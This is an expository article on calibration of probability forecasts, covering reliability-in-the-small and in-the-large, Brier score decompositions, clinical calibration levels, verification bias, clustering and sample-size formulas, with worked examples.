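# Calibration of probability assessments: measuring and testing "reliability in the small"

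## What it means for probabilities to be calibrated

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she gives a 60% chance of rain, on 30% of the days for which she gives 30%, and so on for every other probability she uses. Similarly, if a calibrated model gives each of several hundred patients a 10% chance of having a malignant tumour, about one in ten of them should have one.

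According to *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026), meteorologists were the first to develop the idea of calibration, for precipitation forecasts. Psychologists, medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers took it up later, often under the name "reliability". Calibration is useful in practice because people can take a calibrated probability at face value. In *Calibration*, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. Such a model may rank couples well by their chances but greatly overestimate all of those chances, giving false hope to couples who hear only their own estimate.

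An *assessor* is the person, statistical model or diagnostic system that gives the probabilities. A *record* is the list of cases used to check calibration. Each case includes the probability the assessor gave beforehand and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Write $f$ for the forecast and $Y$ for the outcome. The assessor is calibrated if

$$E[Y \mid f] = f.$$

The left side is the average outcome among cases that share the same forecast. Because $Y$ is always 0 or 1, this average is the share of those cases in which the event happened. When $f = 0.3$, the equation becomes the statement about rain on 30% of the days, and it has to hold at every forecast value the assessor uses. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, call the general version of this condition auto-calibration, meaning that, given the forecast, the outcome follows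 the distribution the forecast describes. Auto-calibration is hard to check for outcomes with many possible values, such as tomorrow's temperature, so statisticians use various weaker conditions instead. For a yes-or-no event, many of those weaker conditions are equivalent to the equation above.

The equation describes a long run, or a population, and a finite record will almost never satisfy it exactly. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly three rainy days is only about 27%. Even an ideal assessor's forecasts will therefore usually differ from the observed frequencies in a short record, and much of the work in checking calibration is distinguishing these chance differences from those caused by miscalibration.

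### Why one outcome settles nothing

A single outcome can prove a probability forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, she may still have been right, because a 30% chance allows for rain. A dry day wouldn't confirm her forecast either, since it is also consistent with forecasts of 5% and 60%.

A single outcome gives a little evidence about which of two forecasters to prefer. If one forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain and a colleague gives 60%, rain favours the colleague by odds of two to one, and a dry day favours the first forecaster by seven to four. This evidence is too weak to decide between them until many cases have accumulated, and even then it only compares the two forecasters and does not show that either probability was correct for that day.

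Checking calibration doesn't require knowing each day's true probability of rain, because the days in the 30% group need have nothing in common except the forecast. Judging a forecast by how close it comes to the true probability would require defining that probability. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) discusses defining it as the long-run frequency of rain on all days identical to today in every relevant respect at the time of the forecast. Dawid doubted that anyone could select those days in practice, or that two forecasters would agree on the selection.

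Whether a forecaster is calibrated therefore depends on which cases are checked. Suppose she forecasts a 30% chance of rain on equal numbers of summer and winter days, and it rains on 20% of those summer days and 40% of those winter days. Her 30% forecasts are calibrated over the year but ten points too low in winter. Dawid allowed the person checking to pick nearly any set of days, provided that the decision to include a day used only what was known before its outcome. Without that restriction, the checker could pick only the dry days and push the observed frequency to zero for any forecaster.

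### Reliability in the small and in the large

The phrase "reliability-in-the-small" grew out of attempts to split the Brier score into components. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in 1950. For yes-or-no events, it is now usually defined as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25 whatever happens.

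Sanders (1963), in *On Subjective Probability Forecasting*, divided forecasting into two tasks. The forecaster first sorts occasions into classes by how likely the event is, and then labels each class with a probability. Sanders showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of the sorting and a measure of the labelling. In the abstract, Sanders called these two qualities "sharpness" and "validity", terms taken from other writers. The psychologist J. Frank Yates later traced the word "reliability", for the labelling part, to a technical report that Sanders wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958.

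It was Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, who added "in-the-small". Yates had derived another way of splitting the Brier score, and one of its components looked confusingly like Sanders's reliability. The two needed separate names:

- *Reliability-in-the-small* is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the event frequency among the cases given that value.
- *Reliability-in-the-large* is the squared gap between the average forecast over the whole record and the overall event frequency.

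For both numbers, a lower "reliability" is better and 0 is perfect, contrary to the word's ordinary meaning. Yates used "calibration" for the quality itself, so an assessor with low reliability-in-the-small has good calibration-in-the-small.

Yates's data show a clear failure of calibration in the large, which is visible without sorting the forecasts into categories. Thirty-eight students and faculty members gave probabilities for the results of 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games, but the subjects' average probability of a home win was about 51%, almost 14 points lower. Yates suggested two general explanations for such a gap. The assessor may not know how common the event is, or may have a response habit that shifts the probabilities in one direction. The second explanation has some support here, because the subjects moved their forecasts toward 50% when they felt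 they knew little about the teams.

Calibration in the small implies calibration in the large, because if forecast and frequency match at every value, their averages match too. The converse doesn't hold, because errors can cancel. For example, an assessor might give 20% to half the cases and 60% to the other half, while the event happens in 40% of each half. The average forecast and the overall frequency are both 40%, so calibration in the large is perfect, even though every forecast differs from the observed frequency by 20 percentage points.

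### Coherence is a different matter

Probabilities can also be wrong in a way that can be detected without knowing any outcome. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain has violated the axioms of probability, which require the two to add to 100%. If they are willing to bet at those odds, a bookmaker can sell them a 70-cent ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. They will spend $1.10 and collect $1 whether or not it rains. Probabilities that obey the axioms are called *coherent*.

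Yates called coherence "internal consistency" and distinguished it from "external correspondence", the degree to which forecasts anticipate what actually happens. Winkler and Murphy, in *"Good" Probability Assessors* (1968), had already proposed two standards for judging meteorologists, one normative and one substantive. Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A desert forecaster who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent, because the two probabilities sum to 100%, but greatly overestimates the chance of rain.

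Probabilities can be calibrated without being coherent, though this is less obvious. Suppose days fall into two equal groups, with rain on 20% of the days in the first group and 40% in the second. When asked about rain, an assessor says 20% for each day in the first group and 40% for each day in the second. When asked separately about dry weather, the same assessor says 70% every day, which is the overall frequency of dry days. Each series of answers is perfectly calibrated, but the two answers add to 90% on days in the first group and 110% on days in the second, while coherence requires 100%.

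Coherence and calibration are linked, but the link is less helpful than it first seems. Dawid considered a forecaster who makes a new forecast each day, learns the outcome, and derives every forecast from one coherent set of beliefs. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, on any set of days that meets the restriction described above. This certainty is only the forecaster's own, and the beliefs behind it may fit the world badly, so an assessor's calibration still has to be checked against the record. Dawid regarded the theorem as an embarrassment for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is that confident and a coherent one could not learn from a bad record that the confidence was misplaced.

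### Discrimination and the base-rate forecaster

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. A second gives a 10% chance on 50 of the days, and it rains on 5 of them. On the other 50 days, the second forecaster gives a 50% chance, and it rains on 25 of them.

| | Forecasts | Rainy days | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 30% on 100 days | 30 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
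| Second forecaster | 10% on 50 days; 50% on 50 days | 5; 25 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, in the small and in the large. The first gives every day the same probability, the *base rate*, which is the overall frequency of the event. The second has *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities when the event happens than when it does not.

The last column gives the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a random case with the event received a higher probability than a random case without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means complete separation. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates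 this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC among 894 women was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would make even a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but the AUC would still be 0.91. Good discrimination is therefore no evidence of calibration, nor is the first forecaster's calibration evidence of discrimination. The Brier score depends on both, which is why the second forecaster's is better.

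Meteorologists have called the base-rate forecaster a "no skill" forecaster. Yates thought this a little unfair. Most people have no idea what share of personal loans ends in default, and a layperson's constant forecast would probably be much further from the true rate than an experienced banker's. Two of the basketball subjects each gave one number throughout, 50% and 60% respectively. Neither gave the 65% that would have made a constant forecast calibrated, although over 20 games the five-point gap between 60% and 65% amounts to a single game.

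The base-rate forecaster is most useful as a benchmark, because a raw Brier score depends heavily on how common the event is. Yates imagined two diagnosticians with scores of 0.13 and 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first one's patients and 45% of the second one's, so constant forecasts of those base rates would have scored 0.09 and about 0.25. The first diagnostician had the better (lower) raw score but did worse than the base-rate forecaster, while the second did slightly better than it. Of the 38 basketball subjects, only nine beat the base-rate forecaster.

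### Four levels of calibration in medicine

Medical statisticians now use a finer scale. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four levels of calibration, each of which implies the one before it.

| Level | What has to hold | Yates's term |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast equals the overall event frequency | Calibration-in-the-large |
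| Weak | Mean calibration holds, and the forecasts are on average neither too extreme nor too moderate | None |
| Moderate | Among cases with the same forecast, the event frequency equals that forecast | Calibration-in-the-small |
| Strong | The event frequency equals the forecast for every combination of predictor values | None |

Moderate calibration means that $E[Y \mid f] = f$. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* states it as $P[Y = 1 \mid S = r] = r$, where $S$ is the model's risk estimate. Most people who say "calibrated" without qualification mean moderate calibration.

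ADNEX passed one part of the scale and failed another. Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more malignant tumours among the 894 women than the model's probabilities added up to, so it failed at the mean level, but the spread of its forecasts was about right. The *calibration slope* measures spread. It is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the forecast, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, too high for high-risk cases and too low for low-risk ones. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05). A model for coronary artery disease that Van Calster and colleagues describe did worse on both counts when other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It overestimated risk on average, and its slope was 0.63.

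The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues uses "calibration-in-the-small" for the spread of the forecasts, which the slope measures. Yates uses the phrase for agreement at each forecast value, a stricter standard that appears two rows down from the top of the table. Suppose an assessor gives 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% equally often, and the event happens in 23%, 30%, 70% and 77% of the respective cases. The average forecast is exactly right and the slope is 1.00 to two decimals, so the assessor is calibrated in the weak sense. But the 40% and 60% forecasts are each wrong by ten points, so the assessor fails Yates's standard. From here on, *reliability-in-the-small* has Yates's meaning.

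Strong calibration goes further than most uses require. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk to a group of women, half premenopausal and half postmenopausal, and that 10% of the premenopausal women and 30% of the postmenopausal women have the disease. The model is moderately calibrated at 20% but not strongly calibrated, because menopausal status, which it could have used as a predictor, still separates women with different risks. A strongly calibrated model would have to be fully correct. Van Calster and colleagues considered this unrealistic, and harmful as a goal because it encourages overly complex models. There is also a more principled reason to stop at moderate calibration. Resin and colleagues point out that auto-calibration is the strongest condition that can be stated using forecasts and outcomes alone. Anything stronger needs further facts about each case, which a record of probabilities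 and outcomes does not contain.

Moderate calibration is also enough to ensure that decisions based on a model are not harmful, meaning that they are on average no worse than the better of treating everyone and treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues proved this in their 2016 paper. Such decisions use a *decision threshold*, the probability at or above which one acts. For ADNEX, clinicians often recommend advanced surgery from a 10% probability of malignancy upward, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

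## Collecting the forecasts and outcomes

Most of the work of compiling a record lies in deciding which cases belong in it and what counts as the event.

The event needs a definition before the first forecast. "Rain tomorrow" could mean a trace at one gauge or a millimetre anywhere in the city, and a 30% forecast might be right for one and wrong for the other. Diagnoses raise the same problem. Doctors can confirm or rule out appendicitis by examining the removed appendix under a microscope, or by waiting to see whether the patient recovers without surgery. Microscopy finds more cases because it also detects mild inflammation that would have cleared by itself. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) therefore treats the two methods as defining the disease differently.

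The assessor also has to record the probability before the outcome is known. For a human forecaster, a dated note is enough. Language models are harder to check because researchers often test them on past events ("backtesting"), and the models' training text may already contain the results. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't solve this because, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge come from after that date. A model that recalls results can give 95% forecasts that nearly always come true, which makes its confidence look more justified than it would be for future events.

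*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes subtler leaks. In one example, a date-restricted search returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. Journalists write less about a company after it shuts down, so questions drawn from later news will rarely ask about its prospects, even though many such questions would have been reasonable beforehand. The paper recommends keeping only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer. Forecasting future events avoids the problem, but the outcomes can take months or years to arrive.

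Whoever determines the outcome should do so without using the forecast. A radiologist who knows that a model gave a 90% chance of cancer may read an ambiguous scan as cancer, and high forecasts will then appear to come true more often than they do. The definition of the outcome can also tie it to the forecast. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* warns of "incorporation bias" when a molecular test is both an input to the model and part of the evidence that a nodule is benign.

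Finally, the cases should resemble those on which people will use the assessor. *Testing the Transportability of the Psychosis Metabolic Risk Calculator in Canada (Quebec)* found that PsyMetRiC, a British calculator of metabolic risk for people with psychosis, overestimated risk in Quebec. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* found that it generally underestimated risk among Dutch patients with chronic psychotic disorders. Neither result would reliably indicate how well calibrated it is in a third population.

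### Checking a model on the data it was fitted to

A model nearly always looks well calibrated on the cases used to build it. Ordinary logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes as likely as possible, so shrinking all the forecasts toward the average cannot improve the fit. The calibration slope in the fitting data is therefore always 1, as *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) notes. The average forecast also equals the event frequency. Both results hold even for a model fitted to coin flips.

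Some published papers still assess a model's calibration on the data used to develop it. *Associations of skeletal muscle volume and density with cardiovascular events* reports good calibration for a model of cardiovascular risk in 391 dialysis patients, but acknowledges that the calibration curve comes from the same patients as the model.

On new data the slope is often below 1, because the model was fitted partly to chance patterns in the original data. If the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is zero, the event happens in about 75% of the cases given a probability of 90% and about 25% of those given 10%. In *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures*, the slope among 140 new patients was 0.464 (95% confidence interval 0.309 to 0.619). The small sample doesn't explain a slope that far below 1, but differences between the new patients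 and those used to develop the model may have contributed as well as overfitting.

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish two remedies. Internal validation guards against overfitting by testing the model on cases from the same population, for example by holding some back from the fitting. External validation uses cases from another place, period or setting, so it can also reveal that the model doesn't transfer. The ADNEX results in the previous section came from external validation. ADNEX's developers used data on 5,909 patients who joined their study between 1999 and 2012, and the 894 women in the test joined between 2015 and 2019.

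### Confirming the diagnosis in only some patients

Doctors often order the definitive test only for patients they already suspect are ill. For instance, angiography can confirm a blood clot in the lung, but it is invasive and risky. De Groot and colleagues report that doctors now consider it unethical in low-risk patients. The distortion caused by this selective testing is called *verification bias*.

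Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% chance of having a disease, and 10 of them have it. Thirty of the patients have a symptom that the model doesn't take as an input. Eight of those 30 have the disease, compared with 2 of the other 70.

- If doctors test only the 30 patients with the symptom, and the record leaves out everyone else, the observed frequency is 8 out of 30, or 27%. The model seems to underestimate the risk badly.
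- If the record counts the 70 untested patients as healthy, the frequency is 8 out of 100, and the model seems to overestimate slightly.
- If doctors test 30 patients at random, they will find about three cases, and the frequency will be about right.

Choosing which patients to verify by something other than the forecast can bias the observed frequencies. De Groot and colleagues explain that the share of ill patients among those with a given test result stays unbiased when that result alone determines who gets the definitive test. The same reasoning applies to forecasts. If a clinic biopsied everyone with a forecast above 20% and a random tenth of the rest, the frequency of disease at each forecast value would still be unbiased. Measures of discrimination would be biased, because the verified patients would include too many with high forecasts.

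Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes from verified patients with similar characteristics. This works only if the records show why some patients were verified and others weren't, and it can fail when very few ill patients with low forecasts were verified. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* simulated screening studies in which doctors verified 10% of patients overall. A patient in the lowest tenth of test results had a 0.6% chance of verification, so the correction for thousands of patients could depend on a handful of verified ones.

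Using a weaker test for the low-risk patients causes a different error. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of whether a simple elbow-extension test could rule out fractures. Patients with a positive result were to have an X-ray, and those with a negative result were to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days. Contrary to the protocol, 181 patients with negative results had X-rays. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the figures, assuming that chance alone decided which patients with negative results had one. After this correction, the share of negative results that were right was below the study's target of 97%. When probability forecasts are checked in this way, the weaker test misses events among the low forecasts, so forecasts that are too low can appear correct.

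### Treatment that prevents the event

Some forecasts, unlike forecasts of rain, can change the outcome. For example, a forecast of a heart attack may lead a doctor to prescribe drugs that prevent it. The patient is then recorded as not having had a heart attack, so a forecast that was correct for an untreated patient looks too high.

Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured this effect in simulations. Their model predicted risk without treatment and was well calibrated for untreated patients, about 20% of whom had the event. They then gave half the patients a treatment that halved the odds of the event, with high-risk patients more likely to receive it. The number of events fell to 76% of what the model predicted. When three-quarters of the patients received a stronger treatment, it fell to 49%. The gap was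 widest among high-risk patients, so a correct model's high forecasts can look too extreme.

Leaving out the treated patients brought the ratio of observed to expected events back to about 1, but it also removed many of the high-risk patients, for whom calibration often matters most. A better method also gives more weight to the untreated patients who resemble them, so that an untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as four patients. This weighting also gave a ratio of 1.00 in the main simulation. The weighted ratio became very unstable when nearly everyone above a risk threshold received treatment, and the method failed when doctors chose patients partly by a strong risk factor missing from the data. In the worst such case the weighted ratio was 0.38, much further from the truth than the 0.76 obtained by ignoring treatment.

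Whether to correct for treatment depends on what the forecast means. If it describes risk under usual care, and the treatment is part of usual care, the treated patients should stay in the record uncorrected. A model can also become out of date as usual care improves. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* found that a tool for IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease, overestimated five-year risk in its intermediate- to highest-risk groups. The paper plausibly attributes this to new drugs, but a tool that overestimated risk from the start would produce the same result.

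### Repeated and clustered cases

Five scans of one patient, or fifty questions about one election, are not independent cases. If the forecaster misjudges the election, many of the fifty forecasts will go wrong together. Counting them as independent makes the error bars too narrow, so bad luck can look like proof of miscalibration, though it doesn't necessarily bias the observed frequency itself.

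Patients from the same hospital also form a cluster. In *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling*, Barreñada, Campo and colleagues (2025) evaluated ADNEX on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals, which they combined into 14 clusters. The share of malignant tumours ranged from 16% to 72% across clusters. Differences between clusters accounted for about 15% of the variation in underlying risk on the log-odds scale.

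For clusters of equal size $m$, the usual approximation is that clustering multiplies the variance of an average by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. For calibration, the relevant correlation is between the gaps separating outcome from forecast. It is usually smaller than the correlation between the outcomes themselves, since good forecasts already reflect some of the differences between hospitals. Even a small correlation matters. With 25 patients from each of 20 hospitals and $\rho = 0.05$, the multiplier is 2.2, and the 500 patients tell us about as much about the average gap as 227 independent ones. Analysts can allow for this by resampling whole clusters instead of single cases.

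Pooling can also hide differences between hospitals. If a model overestimates risk in one hospital and underestimates it in another, the pooled record may look well calibrated. Barreñada and colleagues recommend fitting a calibration curve in each hospital, combining the curves, and drawing an interval in which a new hospital's curve would probably lie. For a doctor at a hospital outside the study, that interval is more informative than the average curve.

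### Several competing diagnoses

Suppose a physician sees 100 patients with breathlessness, each of whom has exactly one of three conditions. She gives a probability for each condition, so she makes three forecasts per patient.

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Lung clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 patients: forecast | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| First 50 patients: actual cases | 35 (70%) | 5 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
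| Other 50 patients: forecast | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Other 50 patients: actual cases | 15 (30%) | 25 (50%) | 10 (20%) |

Her calibration depends on which forecasts go into the record:

- **Leading diagnosis only.** Her leading diagnosis always has a probability of 60%, and it is right for 35 + 25 = 60 of the 100 patients. She is perfectly calibrated.
- **Every probability, pooled.** The 60% forecasts are right, but only 20% of the diagnoses given 30% are correct, and so are 20% of those given 10%.
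- **One disease at a time.** She underestimates pneumonia when she gives it 60%, always overestimates heart failure, and gives lung clots half their true frequency.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, argue that the first approach, which they call confidence calibration, is hard to interpret for decisions. They propose checking the leading forecasts separately for each diagnosis. In the example, this would show that a leading forecast of 60% is right 70% of the time for pneumonia and 50% of the time for heart failure. It would still miss any error in the forecasts for lung clots, because they are never the leading diagnosis.

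In practice too, forecasts can be miscalibrated in different directions for different diagnoses or outcomes. *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration* tested a model that predicts how much of a brain tumour surgeons will remove. Among 174 new patients, its forecasts of complete removal were overconfident, while those for the two less complete categories tended to be too low.

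The best choice of forecasts to check depends on the decision they will inform. A doctor deciding whether to scan for a lung clot needs the clot forecasts to be calibrated, however well calibrated the forecasts for the leading diagnoses are. ADNEX gives one probability for a benign tumour and one for each of four kinds of malignant tumour. Barreñada and colleagues added up the four malignant probabilities because they were checking the overall risk of malignancy. Pooling every probability gives the largest record, but its size overstates the evidence, because the physician's 300 forecasts come from only 100 patients and the three for each patient must add to 100%.

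### How many cases are enough

If $n$ independent cases share a forecast and the event has probability $p$ in each, the standard error of the observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

| True probability | 20 cases | 100 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 points | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 30% | 10.2 points | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 50% | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 2.2 points |

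If an assessor assigns a probability of 30% to each of 20 cases, the event could easily occur in anywhere from 10% to 50% of them, even if the assessor is perfectly calibrated. That range is about two standard errors either side of 30%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

The "two standard errors" rule is unreliable in small groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it when a language model is tested on fewer than a few hundred cases. If an event has a 10% chance in each of 20 cases, there is a 12% chance that it never happens. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, because the observed frequency is zero. An exact 95% interval, computed from the binomial distribution, runs from 0% to about 17%.

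Published recommendations count events and non-events, because a thousand cases with only five events give an imprecise estimate of how often the event happens. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give the usual rule as 100 events and 100 non-events for the calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. Many studies don't meet these minimums. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults* reviewed nine tests of models for care-home admission and found that seven had fewer than 100 events and only one reported calibration.

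The 2024 paper also shows how much the curve can vary when the sample is small. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. At a forecast of 90%, the estimated frequencies ranged from about 60% to 100%.

Newer formulas calculate the sample size for a particular model and population. To estimate the ratio of observed to expected events, Riley and colleagues derived in 2021

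$$N = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi \, s^2},$$

where $\phi$ is the expected event frequency and $s$ is the target standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. With $\phi = 0.5$ and $s = 0.051$, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.9 to 1.1, $N$ is 385.

The calibration slope usually needs more cases. Let $L$ be the log-odds of a forecast $f$, and let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the averages of $f(1-f)$, $f(1-f)L$ and $f(1-f)L^2$ over the expected forecasts. If the model is well calibrated, the required number is

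$$N = \frac{a}{s^2(ac - b^2)},$$

where $s$ is now the target standard error of the slope. The more the forecasts vary, the fewer cases the formula requires, since a slope is hard to estimate when all the forecasts are close together. For a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, Riley and colleagues expected $a = 0.1289$, $b = -0.1237$ and $c = 0.2784$. A target of $s = 0.051$ then requires 2,407 patients, about 529 of them with thrombosis, far more than the rules of thumb suggest.

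A precise slope doesn't guarantee a precise curve, so the 2024 paper recommends simulating curves at the planned sample size to see how much they vary. For the covid-19 model, the results were:

| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the simulated curves |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 points |

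Riley and colleagues chose a sample of 949 patients because more than doubling it would have narrowed the spread only slightly. When the curve cannot be precise across the whole range, they think it should at least be precise around the probabilities at which doctors would change their decision.

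## Grouping the forecasts and scoring reliability in the small

The simplest check on a record of forecasts is to group the cases by forecast and count how often the event happened in each group. In the invented record below, Assessor A gave probabilities for 200 independent cases, using only five values.

| Forecast | Cases | Events | Event frequency | Forecast minus frequency | Standard error of the frequency |
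|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 12 | 15% | −5 points | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 40 | 14 | 35% | −5 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0 | 9.1 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 points | 8.9 points |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | +15 points | 9.7 points |
| All | 200 | 74 | 37% | 0 | 3.4 points |

A's average forecast is 37%, the same as the overall event frequency, so A's calibration in the large is perfect. A's calibration in the small is imperfect because the forecasts in this record are too extreme. The event happened more often than A forecast when A thought it unlikely, and less often when A thought it likely.

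A *reliability diagram* plots the same information, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the event frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal. A's first two points are above it, the third is on it and the last two are below, so the line through them is flatter than the diagonal. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at its group's average forecast, since the midpoint of the group's range can mislead when the forecasts bunch at one end. Lane also draws error bars, which matter here because all five of A's points are within two standard errors of the diagonal.

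### Averaging the gaps

Let $N$ be the number of cases, $N_j$ the number given the forecast $f_j$, and $d_j$ the event frequency among them. Reliability-in-the-small is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - d_j)^2.$$

For A this is

$$\frac{80(0.05)^2 + 40(0.05)^2 + 30(0)^2 + 30(0.10)^2 + 20(0.15)^2}{200} = \frac{1.05}{200} = 0.00525.$$

The square root, 0.072, is easier to picture: A's forecasts typically miss the observed frequency by about seven percentage points.

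Machine-learning researchers more often use the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps instead of their squares. A's ECE is 12/200 = 0.06, or six percentage points. When forecasts take many different values, researchers sort them into groups, or "bins", and compare each bin's event frequency with its average forecast, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes.

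Squaring gives large gaps more influence. The 90% forecasts make up a tenth of A's record but contribute a quarter of the ECE and 43% of reliability-in-the-small. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) used squared gaps in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* because very badly calibrated predictions tend to do more harm. They and others also use the name ECE for versions based on squares, so ECEs from different papers may not be comparable.

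### Reliability as a part of the Brier score

Sanders's split of the Brier score follows from a little algebra. In any one category, the error $f_j - Y$ is the sum of $f_j - d_j$, which is the same for every case, and $d_j - Y$, which averages zero. When we square the sum and take the average, the cross term therefore vanishes. What remains is $(f_j - d_j)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, which for outcomes of 0 and 1 is $d_j(1-d_j)$. Among A's 70% forecasts, for example, the average squared error is 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.25. Averaging over all the categories gives

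$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j d_j(1-d_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(f_j-d_j)^2.$$

For A, the Brier score splits into 0.194 = 0.18875 + 0.00525. The first term is what Yates called the *Sanders resolution*, and the second is reliability-in-the-small. The Sanders resolution is zero if each category contains only events or only non-events, so lower is better. Miscalibration accounts for less than 3% of A's score, and such a small share seems to be common. Yates cites Sanders's later review of years of weather forecasting, in which reliability typically made up a much smaller part of the score than resolution did.

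In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy took the split one step further. Part of the Sanders resolution is outside the assessor's control, because it depends on how common the event is. With $\bar d$ for the overall event frequency, the variance of all the outcomes is $\bar d(1-\bar d)$. This equals the average variance within the categories plus the variance between them, so

$$\text{Brier} = \bar d(1-\bar d) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(d_j-\bar d)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j(f_j-d_j)^2.$$

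For A, 0.194 = 0.2331 − 0.04435 + 0.00525. The middle term, the *Murphy resolution*, measures how far the event frequencies in the categories spread around the overall frequency, and higher is better.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, obtains the same terms by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same cases:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
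| The base rate, 37%, for every case | 0.2331 |
| A's own forecasts | 0.1940 |
| A's forecasts, each replaced by the event frequency in its category | 0.18875 |

Reliability is what A would gain by relabelling the categories correctly (0.194 − 0.18875 = 0.00525). Resolution is the advantage of the relabelled forecasts over the base rate (0.2331 − 0.18875 = 0.04435). But the relabelling uses hindsight. The 75% in the last category comes from only 20 cases and is partly luck, so new forecasts of 75% would probably not fit new cases as well. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the decomposition overstates how good a score an assessor could reach by recalibrating.

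The resolution term uses the forecast values only to group cases. Yates illustrated this with two market analysts. Stocks rise 20% of the time when the first analyst gives them a 20% chance of rising, and 70% of the time when he says 70%. They always rise when the second says 20% and never rise when he says 70%. The second analyst is very poorly calibrated but has perfect resolution. Yates thought a smart investor should prefer him, buying whenever he says 20% and selling whenever he says 70%.

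### The covariance decomposition

Yates's own decomposition needs no categories. It treats the Brier score as the average squared difference between two variables, the forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = S_d^2 + S_f^2 + (\bar f - \bar d)^2 - 2S_{fd}.$$

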